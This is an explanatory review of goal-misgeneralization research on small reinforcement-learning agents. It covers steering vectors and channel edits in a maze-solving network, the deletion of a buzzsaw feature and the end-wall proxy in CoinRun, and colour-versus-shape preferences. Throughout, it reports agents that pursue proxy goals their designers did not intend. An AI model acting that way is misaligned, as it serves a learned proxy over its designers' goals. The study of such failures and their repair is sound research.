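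To measure how well this worked, they scored each square by the route that leads to it. If the shortest route takes $t$ steps, and the policy $\pi$ gives probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the correct move at step $i$, the score is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the route, so a route doesn't score lower merely for being long. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695.

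On a route of 20 steps, a score of 0.695 means that the mouse has less than a 0.1% chance of getting there without a wrong move, and a score of 0.95 means that it has a 36% chance. The scores are therefore not success rates, and a mouse that makes a wrong move can still turn round and arrive later. The averages also combine squares that are easy to reach with squares that are nearly impossible to reach.

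It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating the rates, that in the largest mazes the edit would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Editing improved the mouse's chances of reaching squares at every distance from the route. But the mouse was still drawn to the top-right corner throughout, and it sometimes ignored the false cheese, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

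Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. If so, the mouse might still be able to pursue the cheese with all eleven channels deleted. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, a later study of a maze game with keys, starts from these channels.

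### Subtracting the cheese

The most effective removal used a steering vector and affected the whole layer. Let $A(m, c, x)$ be the layer's activations for a maze with walls $m$, cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, and let $x_0$ be the mouse's starting square. The cheese vector is

$$d_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, x_0) - A(m, \varnothing, x_0),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the maze has no cheese. The researchers computed it once for each maze and then subtracted it at every step, wherever the mouse was.

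On the starting square, this is bound to hide the cheese, since

$$A(m, c, x_0) - d_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, \varnothing, x_0).$$

Once the mouse moves, the result is no longer guaranteed, because the cheese might affect the activations differently when the mouse is somewhere else. The subtraction remains exact for activations whose patch of the maze includes neither the start nor the mouse. It can be inexact for activations that depend on both the cheese and the mouse, which matter most as the mouse gets close to the cheese.

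At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the subtraction lowered the median probability of the step towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the step towards the corner rose substantially, while the probabilities of other actions, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. When the researchers added random numbers of similar size instead, the mouse's moves became incoherent, so general damage to the network does not explain the subtraction's effect.

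So the mouse could still navigate mazes but stopped pursuing the cheese. The edit worked, but it removed the intended goal and left the proxy goal to guide the mouse's behavior. The equivalent for the cow classifier would be to delete the animal's shape and keep the grass. Whether removing a feature corrects an agent depends on which goal the feature serves, and here the feature that was easy to isolate served the intended goal.

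Turner, who supervised the project, tested whether the result held for the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Beforehand, he gave an 80% probability that the cheese vector would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on nearly all 14. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no such behaviour to remove. The 2 by 2 network rarely did, so its result was ambiguous. The effect was less clean in the 14 by 14 network.

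### Does the mouse still see the cheese?

Mini and colleagues tested whether the subtraction only stops the mouse from seeing the cheese. They compared the edited network in a maze with cheese to the unedited network in the same maze without it. The two made almost exactly the same moves in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7. The researchers conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what subtracting the vector does.

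The vector's behaviour in other mazes supports this reading. The cheese vector from maze 0 also worked in maze 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. It did nothing in maze 3, where the cheese is elsewhere. In general, a vector transferred only if the new cheese was within about two squares of the old position. If subtracting the vector had weakened the mouse's general tendency to seek cheese, the position of the cheese should not have mattered.

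They first hypothesized that the vector was a kind of general cheese motivation, so adding it should have made the mouse more eager for cheese. But adding it had no noticeable effect. This makes sense if the vector encodes "there is cheese here", because the mouse could already see the cheese. Turner found at least one exception, in maze 0, where adding the vector increased cheese-seeking for the network trained on the 6 by 6 region.

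The resemblance to hiding the cheese comes partly from the method. A reader of the original post pointed out that the same subtraction at the input, where the activations are just pixels, would erase the cheese from the picture and do nothing else. He expected something similar in later layers while the network was still decoding the image, and suggested that the subtraction would stop working where the mouse began to plan its moves. The researchers did not map where in the network this change might happen. One of them recalled trying every layer and getting interesting results only at the one they used, but said he had not rechecked.

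### Adding and subtracting the corner

Because every maze has a top-right corner, the researchers needed a different contrast to isolate the mouse's interest in it. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, had noticed that the mouse was more inclined to go to the top right when the reachable squares extended closer to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore took a maze $m$ and made a second version, $m^{+}$, with a path opened to the extreme corner. The top-right vector is

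$$d_{\text{corner}} = A(m^{+}, c, x_0) - A(m, c, x_0).$$

The cheese stays where it is in both mazes. (The formula printed in Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the subtraction and leaves the cheese out of one maze, but the paper's illustration agrees with Turner's description.)

Adding this vector in the original maze made the mouse tend more strongly towards the corner. In maze 0, the unedited mouse settles on the right-hand side below the corner, but with the vector it went all the way up to the corner. Over 100 mazes, the vector clearly raised the probability of stepping towards the corner at the decision square. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and there was none in maze 1.

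Turner also varied the strength of the edit in maze 0. The edit had a minor effect at half strength and a strong effect at full strength. At five and ten times full strength, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly. At 20 times, its behavior degenerated and it moved down and left far too often, presumably because the activations were far outside their usual range.

The corner vector also worked in other mazes, whereas the cheese vector did so only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. The corner vector from maze 0 sent the mouse to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28, it made the mouse tend to go up and then right, but not quite as far as the corner. A vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the wrong place in a large one. With the vector from maze 1, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of maze 60, perhaps because the corner of a small maze occupies a different part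 of the image.

Subtracting the top-right vector was the closest the study came to removing the proxy goal, but it left the mouse about as likely to go to the corner as before. The two edits that did work were adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector. When the researchers made both in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner, with little sign that the edits interfered with each other. Both edits push the mouse's behavior further from what its designers intended.

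### A change of perception or of motivation?

Readers of the original posts disagreed with the researchers about what these edits change. One asked Mini and colleagues why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. That belief should be the first thing to change when the cheese moves.

One of the researchers' two answers was that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to feed different calculations, so each channel could control a separate tendency to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, clamping an activation in channel 88 steered the mouse much as clamping one in channel 55 did, while clamping one in channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

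The other answer was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network's calculation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. On this view, changing where the mouse takes the cheese to be is one way of changing its motivation. Channel 55 can be part of a motivation even if it seems only to record a position, because any motivation consists of simple operations that don't look like motivation when examined one at a time.

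The critic accepted that motivations must reduce to simpler parts but thought the distinction still mattered for control. Suppose someone wants a capable agent to put the red balls in the blue basket. If the agent makes complicated plans, changing its values might reliably lead it to do this, but there may be no false belief that would. The researcher who replied agreed, but he did not think redirecting an advanced system in this way was very practical and was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

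The critic has the stronger argument about removal. Making the mouse represent cheese at an empty square sends it there without changing what it prefers. The old preference would remain if the edit stopped or if the mouse had another way to locate the cheese. The evidence on transfer also fits a change in perceived location better than a general loss of interest in cheese. But it cannot rule out a feature that means "this square is worth reaching", because such a feature would be just as tied to a location.

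Another reader offered a perceptual account of the top-right vector. Suppose the mouse gives each possible destination a score of

$$x + y + 10 \times [\text{cheese found}],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates of the square, counted from the bottom left, and the last term adds 10 if it finds the cheese. Let the best square that it can reach without the cheese be (24, 12), with a score of 36, and let the cheese be at (10, 18), with a score of $28 + 10 = 38$. The mouse goes to the cheese. If an edit makes it represent a path to the extreme corner at (24, 24), that destination scores 48 and the mouse goes there instead. Its preferences are the same as before, and only its picture of the maze has changed.

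This account would also explain why subtracting the vector did nothing. The original maze has no path to the extreme corner, so there is no representation of one to remove, and the scores stay at 36 and 38. The cheese vector works in the opposite direction. Subtracting it hides the cheese, but adding it has no effect because the maze already contains cheese. In both cases, the edit works only when it changes what the maze appears to contain.

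Another participant was not convinced, because if the network uses the path to calculate a general attraction to the top right, subtracting the vector should reduce that attraction even in a maze with no such path. He suggested repeating the edit at a later layer, which would be more likely to represent the attraction itself. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. That explains the effect of adding the vector but not the failure of subtraction.

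A simple experiment would help to decide between these accounts. The vector could have a clear effect when subtracted in the maze with the open path, since

$$A(m^{+}, c, x_0) - d_{\text{corner}} = A(m, c, x_0).$$

At the start, the mouse would then act as it does in the original maze, where it is less drawn to the corner. On the perceptual account, it would no longer perceive a path, but its preference for the top right would be unchanged. The failure of subtraction in ordinary mazes is therefore weak evidence that the proxy goal is hard to remove, because the vector may never have contained that goal.

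### Zeroing a signal to go up

The follow-up study *Localizing goal misgeneralization* came closer to suppressing the proxy by editing a much later part of the same network. Its author found channels in the last convolutional layer that seem to encode directions. The mouse almost always goes up when the activations in channel 121 have a large sum, and right when those in channel 73 do.

These channels reliably indicate the way to the cheese only when the cheese is in its training region. The author looked at decision squares where channel 73 was highly active. With the cheese in the training region, going right led to the cheese in 98% of cases, and the mouse went right. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but going right led to the cheese in only 33% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, it led to the corner.

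The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner, so a signal to go up would usually be misleading. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the edit. In 15.7% of the mazes it found the cheese only after the edit, and in 3.5% it found the cheese only before the edit.

This is a modest repair, and it doesn't show that the mouse now values the corner less, because a mouse that is less inclined to go up will reach the top of the maze less often even if it values the corner as much as before. Other channels also carry directions. In another maze, zeroing 16 of the most important channels changed many of the mouse's moves, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

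The author hypothesizes that the last layers add up pushes from many such components, each of which sometimes moves the mouse along the route to the cheese and sometimes along the route to the corner. If that is right, the proxy goal and the intended one depend on many of the same components, and deleting one that leads the mouse to the corner would also delete some of what leads it to the cheese. This loss would hardly show in the test mazes, because the route to the cheese rarely led up.

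## The CoinRun agents and the removal of hazards, coins and walls

The edits to the maze network concerned places the mouse heads for, but the best-documented removal in CoinRun concerns something the agent avoids. Hilton and colleagues deleted a feature that their network used to detect buzzsaws, and the agent began running into them while still heading for the end of the level. Deleting the coin or the end wall from the activations of an agent that runs past coins would be more informative about proxy goals. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, though other tests of such agents suggest how it would turn out.

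These findings come from separately trained networks. Hilton and colleagues described theirs in 2020, after training it with PPO for about two billion steps on the original version of CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on the Procgen version and then moved the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in Hilton and colleagues' training levels too, so their network could easily have the same fault. Members of the other team checked by running it on levels with moved coins. It ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and carried on to the end. (Those levels lacked the velocity squares that the network had learned to read, so the coin's position was not the only change.)

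### Finding a buzzsaw in the activations

Hilton and colleagues gave their network five convolutional layers instead of 12. With so few layers, most of the features that detect objects were in the third layer, which has 32 channels. The actor and critic share all but the final layer of weights, so an edit to these features can affect both.

The researchers looked for features that influence the critic's estimate. In this game, the estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for time. Let $A$ be the third layer's activations for an image, and let $F(A)$ be the estimate that the later layers compute from them. The contribution of each activation is

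$$A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how much the estimate would change if each activation changed slightly. The integral averages this sensitivity while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The contributions then add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, so they account for the whole difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate for a blank layer.

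The researchers computed the contributions for a few thousand game images and used a compression method, non-negative matrix factorization, to summarise the 32 channels as a few directions. They labelled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. Separate directions responded to buzzsaws, to coins, to enemies moving left, and to the character or enemies moving right. Each direction lay close to a single channel.

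This approach seems to need varied training levels. The researchers trained more networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers rated whether each network's features made sense. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The researchers warn that the ratings were subjective, but the networks trained on 100 levels also finished only about 63% of new levels, and one of these networks seemed to have memorised how long each training level took.

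### Deleting the buzzsaw feature

Hilton and colleagues deleted a feature by building the projection used on classifiers into the weights of the fourth convolutional layer, so that the layer's output no longer depends on the part of its input along the chosen direction. Because that direction is close to a single channel, this is roughly the same as setting the weights applied to that channel to zero. The edit is permanent and leaves the third layer's activations unchanged.

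The researchers made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left. They also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws, which could still kill the character. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
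| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made fatal collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other kinds of failure about the same. General damage to the network would probably have caused more deaths from enemies as well.

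The edit only partly removed the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. It raised the failure rate by 12.39 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.83-point increase caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the editing procedure brought this share to around 50% at most before it harmed the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, much as the maze network seemed to track the cheese in more ways than the eleven known channels.

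The enemy edit was less specific. Deaths from left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69% of levels, and deaths from right-moving enemies rose from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, so the character may fail to notice a left-moving enemy and hit it just after it turns right. Alternatively, the feature may help the network detect enemies moving in either direction. The collision counts do not distinguish between these explanations.

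### Blindness to a hazard

The agent without the buzzsaw feature still finished about 87% of its levels, so it could still run and jump to the end. Nothing suggests that it began heading somewhere else. The feature seems to have helped the agent survive on the way to its targets, which never included buzzsaws.

The agent could also have hit buzzsaws that it still detected but no longer avoided. If the edit had removed avoidance completely, though, the agent should have died about as often as it did with invisible buzzsaws, because detecting them in other ways would not have helped. It died much less often, which is consistent with an agent that detects fewer buzzsaws and avoids the ones it detects. The feature's location in the third layer, which mainly records where objects are, also fits this explanation. A partial loss of avoidance could produce the same numbers, so the evidence for blindness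 is good but not conclusive.

Either way, the buzzsaw feature was useful to the agent, unlike the background feature in the cow classifier, so the edit was not a repair. Hilton and colleagues list as an open question whether editing such agents can improve them or only make them worse.

### What the critic expects at the end wall

Langosco and colleagues first examined the misgeneralizing agent's critic to learn what drives the agent. They recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

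In training, an accurate critic's estimates should also rise towards the end of the level, because discounting reduces the reward less as the agent approaches the coin. The mistake shows up only when the coin is placed elsewhere. An accurate critic would then give a high estimate just before the agent reached a coin in the middle of the level, and a low one at the far end if the agent had run past the coin. This critic had apparently learned to use the end of the level as a sign that the reward was near.

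The team also measured how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, but the resulting maps did not rule out some role for the coin.

Hilton and colleagues' critic seemed to respond to coins on ordinary levels. Its estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved, yellow-brown shape next to a wall as a coin. When members of the other team applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally made no positive contribution. They called this evidence inconclusive. Hilton pointed out that the coin feature might be less active on those levels, or that later layers might give it less weight.

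The coin's contribution to the critic's estimate is hard to measure because coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a training level. Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with a critic whose estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. It could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimates on every training level, but deleting the wall feature would lower the estimate in the first case and raise it in the second. The second possibility looks unlikely for Langosco and colleagues' critic, because its estimate was high at the end even without a coin.

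### Through the wall

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor was heading for the place that the critic rated most highly. If it was, it should have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent kept going right as the estimate fell.

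So the actor and the critic rely on different proxies. The critic's estimate depends on closeness to the wall, while the actor seems just to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic, which helped train the actor, had itself learned a proxy. They attribute the difference between the actor and the critic to different inductive biases.

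A landmark at the end of the level also helps the critic predict the reward, but the actor only has to choose the next move, which near the end of a training level is nearly always to the right. Moving right brings the agent closer to the wall, which raises the critic's estimate and makes moving right more probable in later rounds of PPO. The actor never learned to stop at the wall, because the training level ended when the agent reached it.

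For the same reason, neither the actor nor the critic had any training on the area beyond the wall. The critic's estimate may fall there because the images are unfamiliar, rather than because the agent has gone too far. But the experiment is strong evidence against the wall being the actor's target, since an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or turned back.

"The end of the level" is therefore a loose description of what the agent pursues. The agent would go through the permeable wall whether it was trying to get as far right as possible or only tended to move right, so this test can't distinguish the two.

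### What deleting the coin or the wall should do

No published experiment seems to have deleted either feature from a misgeneralizing CoinRun agent, so the following are predictions.

Deleting the coin feature should change very little. The agent should keep running to the end and should pick up moved coins about as often as before, mostly by accident. The best evidence comes from a replication by Shah and colleagues, who trained agents with a different algorithm and gave them a memory. They tested each agent with the coin visible and with it invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end earned nearly the same reward in both tests. Making the coin invisible removes it from the input, so no later layer can use it. If that hardly changes the reward, deleting the coin from one layer probably won't either.

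Weak evidence suggests that the coin has a small effect on some agents. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible, and their agent missed it less often. A small fall in the number of coins collected would therefore not be surprising.

Deleting the coin feature from Hilton and colleagues' network could also make the agent misjudge its jumps, because the feature responds strongly to one of the velocity squares in the top left of the image when the character is running right at full speed. If the agent then died more often and so collected fewer coins, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had been seeking coins. Deleting the feature only in the right half of the layer's grid would avoid this problem without missing any coins, because coins never appear in the left half of the image.

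Deleting the wall feature should have more effect on the critic. Its estimate should rise less at the end of the level, unless it also recognises the end in some other way. The actor should still move right. If it used the same feature to notice walls it has to jump over, it might get stuck at them, which would be a loss of skill and not a change of target. (When Hilton and colleagues summarised the activations themselves as 16 directions, one responded to long, left-facing walls. They did not report a separate feature for the wall at the end.)

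The agent should not start going after coins in either case. The maze mouse could switch to the corner when an edit hid the cheese because it already tended to go there. The CoinRun agent shows little sign of having a second target it could switch to.

"Move right" might not correspond to an object in the image at all. Suppose an actor only chooses between right and left, and its preference for right is

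$$z = 3 + 0 \times c + 0 \times w,$$

where $c$ represents the coin and $w$ represents the wall. The 3 is a bias, a constant that the last layer adds for every image. The probability of moving right is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.95, and deleting both $c$ and $w$ leaves it there. Deleting the bias would lower it to 0.5, so the agent would wander back and forth. To collect coins, it would need a term that is positive when a coin lies to the right and negative when one lies to the left. No deletion can create that term.

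A real network may be more complicated. The maze network had late channels that seemed to signal "up" and "right", and a CoinRun network could have something similar. But deleting a signal to go right would be a poor repair, because the agent starts at the far left of every level and has to go right to reach the coin.

These predictions could be wrong. If the agent stopped at a permeable wall, or turned back for coins after losing the wall feature, that would mean the wall had been guiding the actor. If the agent collected far fewer coins without the coin feature but died no more often, it must have been seeking coins more than its behaviour suggested.

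### Does the network represent the coin?

The coin feature might be missing from the later layers. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an expert on levels with moved coins. The agent could ask the expert to choose its next action. The researchers hoped the agent would ask for help when it saw a coin in an unusual place.

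The agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It mostly did so at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it encountered a coin in the middle of the level. The paper suggests one interpretation, that the agent realises there is no coin to be found. A simpler possibility is that the agent never reached the wall without a coin beside it during training, so it hadn't learned what to do there. Asking at random times worked better than asking when unsure, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to be useful.

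They then trained two helper networks directly on levels with moved coins to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game image and called the expert on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer and called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. It seemed to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins lay, and not to respond to the coin itself.

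Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The second helper did well by asking near ledges, so training may have done little to make it use a faint coin signal. A probe trained to detect the coin would be a more direct test. The result also concerns a late layer, whereas Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in an early one. A network could easily detect coins in its early layers and then discard the information because its actor doesn't use it.

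Under both possibilities, deleting coin information should barely change the agent's behavior. A late layer may contain hardly any coin information to delete, and deleting it from an early layer would remove something the actor doesn't use.

### Moving the coin during training

Changing the training levels works much better than any of these edits is likely to. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in different proportions of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher proportions reduced it further. One reader of an early online version of their paper estimated from the chart that 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third.

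This small change is enough, even though an agent that missed every moved coin would lose only 2% of its total reward, because PPO scores individual steps. In a level with a moved coin, the whole reward can depend on whether the agent collects the coin or runs past it. Those levels therefore give a strong signal in favour of going to the coin, and the ordinary levels give none against it.

The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the proportion of moved coins increased. He guessed that these agents had learned they should do something more complicated than run right but couldn't yet do it. The researchers counted these cases separately as capability failures, so these failures don't explain the fall in goal misgeneralization.

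Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20% of the level, and this was enough for the agents to collect coins anywhere in the level. They averaged their results over 10 training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. In the recordings in *coinrun videos*, the agent trained with coins only at the end dodges monsters, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out. The agent trained with the wider range dodges monsters just as well but gets the coin.

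The maze agents needed much more variation, since the network trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 region still often ignored cheese elsewhere. The camera may explain the difference. A CoinRun image shows only the character's surroundings, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin in the middle. A maze image shows the whole maze, so the network can learn to respond only to cheese in one part of the image. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A test would require a maze game with a camera that follows the mouse.

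A training procedure can also find the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the researchers limited the cheese in those levels to a small region around the usual corner. Procedures that choose the agent's training levels increased the proportion of such levels, which in some cases reduced misgeneralization when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. These procedures still need a few such levels to start with, so someone must first think of varying the cheese's position.

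### A reward inferred from unlabelled levels

Retraining an agent with moved coins normally requires someone to tell it when it has succeeded on the new levels. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do this with almost no such feedback. Their agent uses a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, mostly by going right, and received no reward. It saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

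A person could then look at an image representing each candidate function and pick the correct one, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function instead of the game's reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions.

The researchers compared both versions with a standard agent and with a simple baseline that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down:

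| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's score of 59.13% is weak evidence that it was seeking coins, because a policy that can't see them does almost as well. Armstrong and colleagues think that the small advantage may come from dodging monsters and avoiding getting stuck. In one of their examples, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind the agent. In the same situation, the ACE agent goes back for the coin. This behavior is better evidence of a new target than the average score, because extra practice at dodging would not make an agent turn round.

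The scores are not comparable with Langosco and colleagues' results, which used a different baseline. Shah and colleagues' test isolates coin-seeking better than the always-right baseline does, because it compares the same agent with and without a visible coin, so the agent's skill at dodging stays the same.

The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not report results for an agent trained with the real reward on the same levels, which would have shown how much of this came from the difficulty of the game and how much from errors in the inferred reward. Their method also depended on the new levels containing coins in places that distinguished the two reward functions, since images from ordinary levels alone could not.

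## Targets picked out by colour or shape, and cues that choose between targets

The maze mouse and the CoinRun agent have proxies that are places or directions, so an experimenter can move the cheese or the coin and see whether the agent follows. Cues are harder to separate from targets when an agent heads for anything of a certain colour, because the colour is both an attribute of the input and part of what the agent pursues. They are also hard to separate when an attribute determines which of several targets the agent pursues without marking any of them.

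### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line instead of cheese. The line could appear anywhere, so no location could serve as a proxy for it. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both randomly placed. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

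Training had not determined whether the agent should pursue yellow things or lines, so its choice of yellow things is goal misgeneralization only if its designers wanted it to pursue lines.

Yellow is a cue for this agent, since its moves depend on which object is yellow. Being at a yellow object can also be its target, just as being in the corner can, because in training the yellow object could be in any direction and the agent had to find a route to it.

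Removing the colour could therefore change the agent's destination. Suppose the agent gives each object a score of

$$s = 2y + \ell,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a yellow object and $\ell$ is 1 for a line, and both are otherwise 0. The gem scores 2 and the red line scores 1, so the agent goes to the gem. If an experimenter deletes $y$, the gem scores 0 and the line still scores 1. The agent now finds its way to the line, and designers who wanted lines would call this a repair.

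As with the cow classifier, this works only if the agent also gives some weight to shape. Otherwise both objects would score 0, and the agent would have nothing to head for.

### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear in about half of the mazes they sampled and the gem in about a fifth. Consider an agent with no preference between the objects. If only one is visible, it goes to that one, and otherwise it is equally likely to reach either first. It would choose the gem

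$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 65\%$$

of the time. The disappearing line could therefore account for part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

To remove this problem, they built a 5 by 5 maze with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. They measured skill by the average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

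They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several navigated well and had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The same training apparently produced some agents that followed colour and others that followed shape.

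Their explanation concerns how the image is stored. The agent receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, known as colour channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Bright | Bright |
| Yellow gem | Bright | Bright |
| Red line | Bright | Dark |
| Green line | Dark | Bright |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see the green line. Training doesn't favour either channel, so which one an agent uses can depend on the random seed.

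To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line.

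Colour channels probably don't fully explain the agents' preferences. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel would need another reason to prefer the line, most likely its shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned the shape and relied less on the colour. They could not explain why agents trained on a red line against a black background, where the line is visible in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

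These results make it harder to remove "yellow" from such an agent. The object looks yellow to a person, but the network may have no feature for yellow, only one for brightness in the green channel. Another agent from the same training procedure may use the red channel instead, so an edit that works on one could fail on the other. If the agent also gets the object's shape from the green channel, deleting everything in that channel would leave it unable to detect the object. The agent would switch to lines, as in the scoring example, only if its later layers represented shape separately from colour.

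Some preferences are also rare enough that a small sample of agents would miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### Preferences that persist through retraining

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's preferences for colours and shapes when it retrains on a new goal. Their agents moved through 8 by 8 mazes. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that didn't reach it carried a penalty of 0.1. The goal could be a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring.

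They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of colour and shape. They then trained copies of each agent further, one for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, so the analysis of preferences covered 108 in total.

The test mazes contained two objects each. Green objects, circles and hollow diamonds appeared only in these tests, bringing the totals to 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

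The agents had no training in choosing between objects like these, so their choices could have been inconsistent. An agent might have preferred a red ring to a blue cross, the blue cross to a green plus, and the green plus to the red ring. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If two objects have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

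$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's comparisons correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining comparisons, excluding near-ties. A single ranking of the objects therefore describes most of an agent's choices. The 89.73% figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

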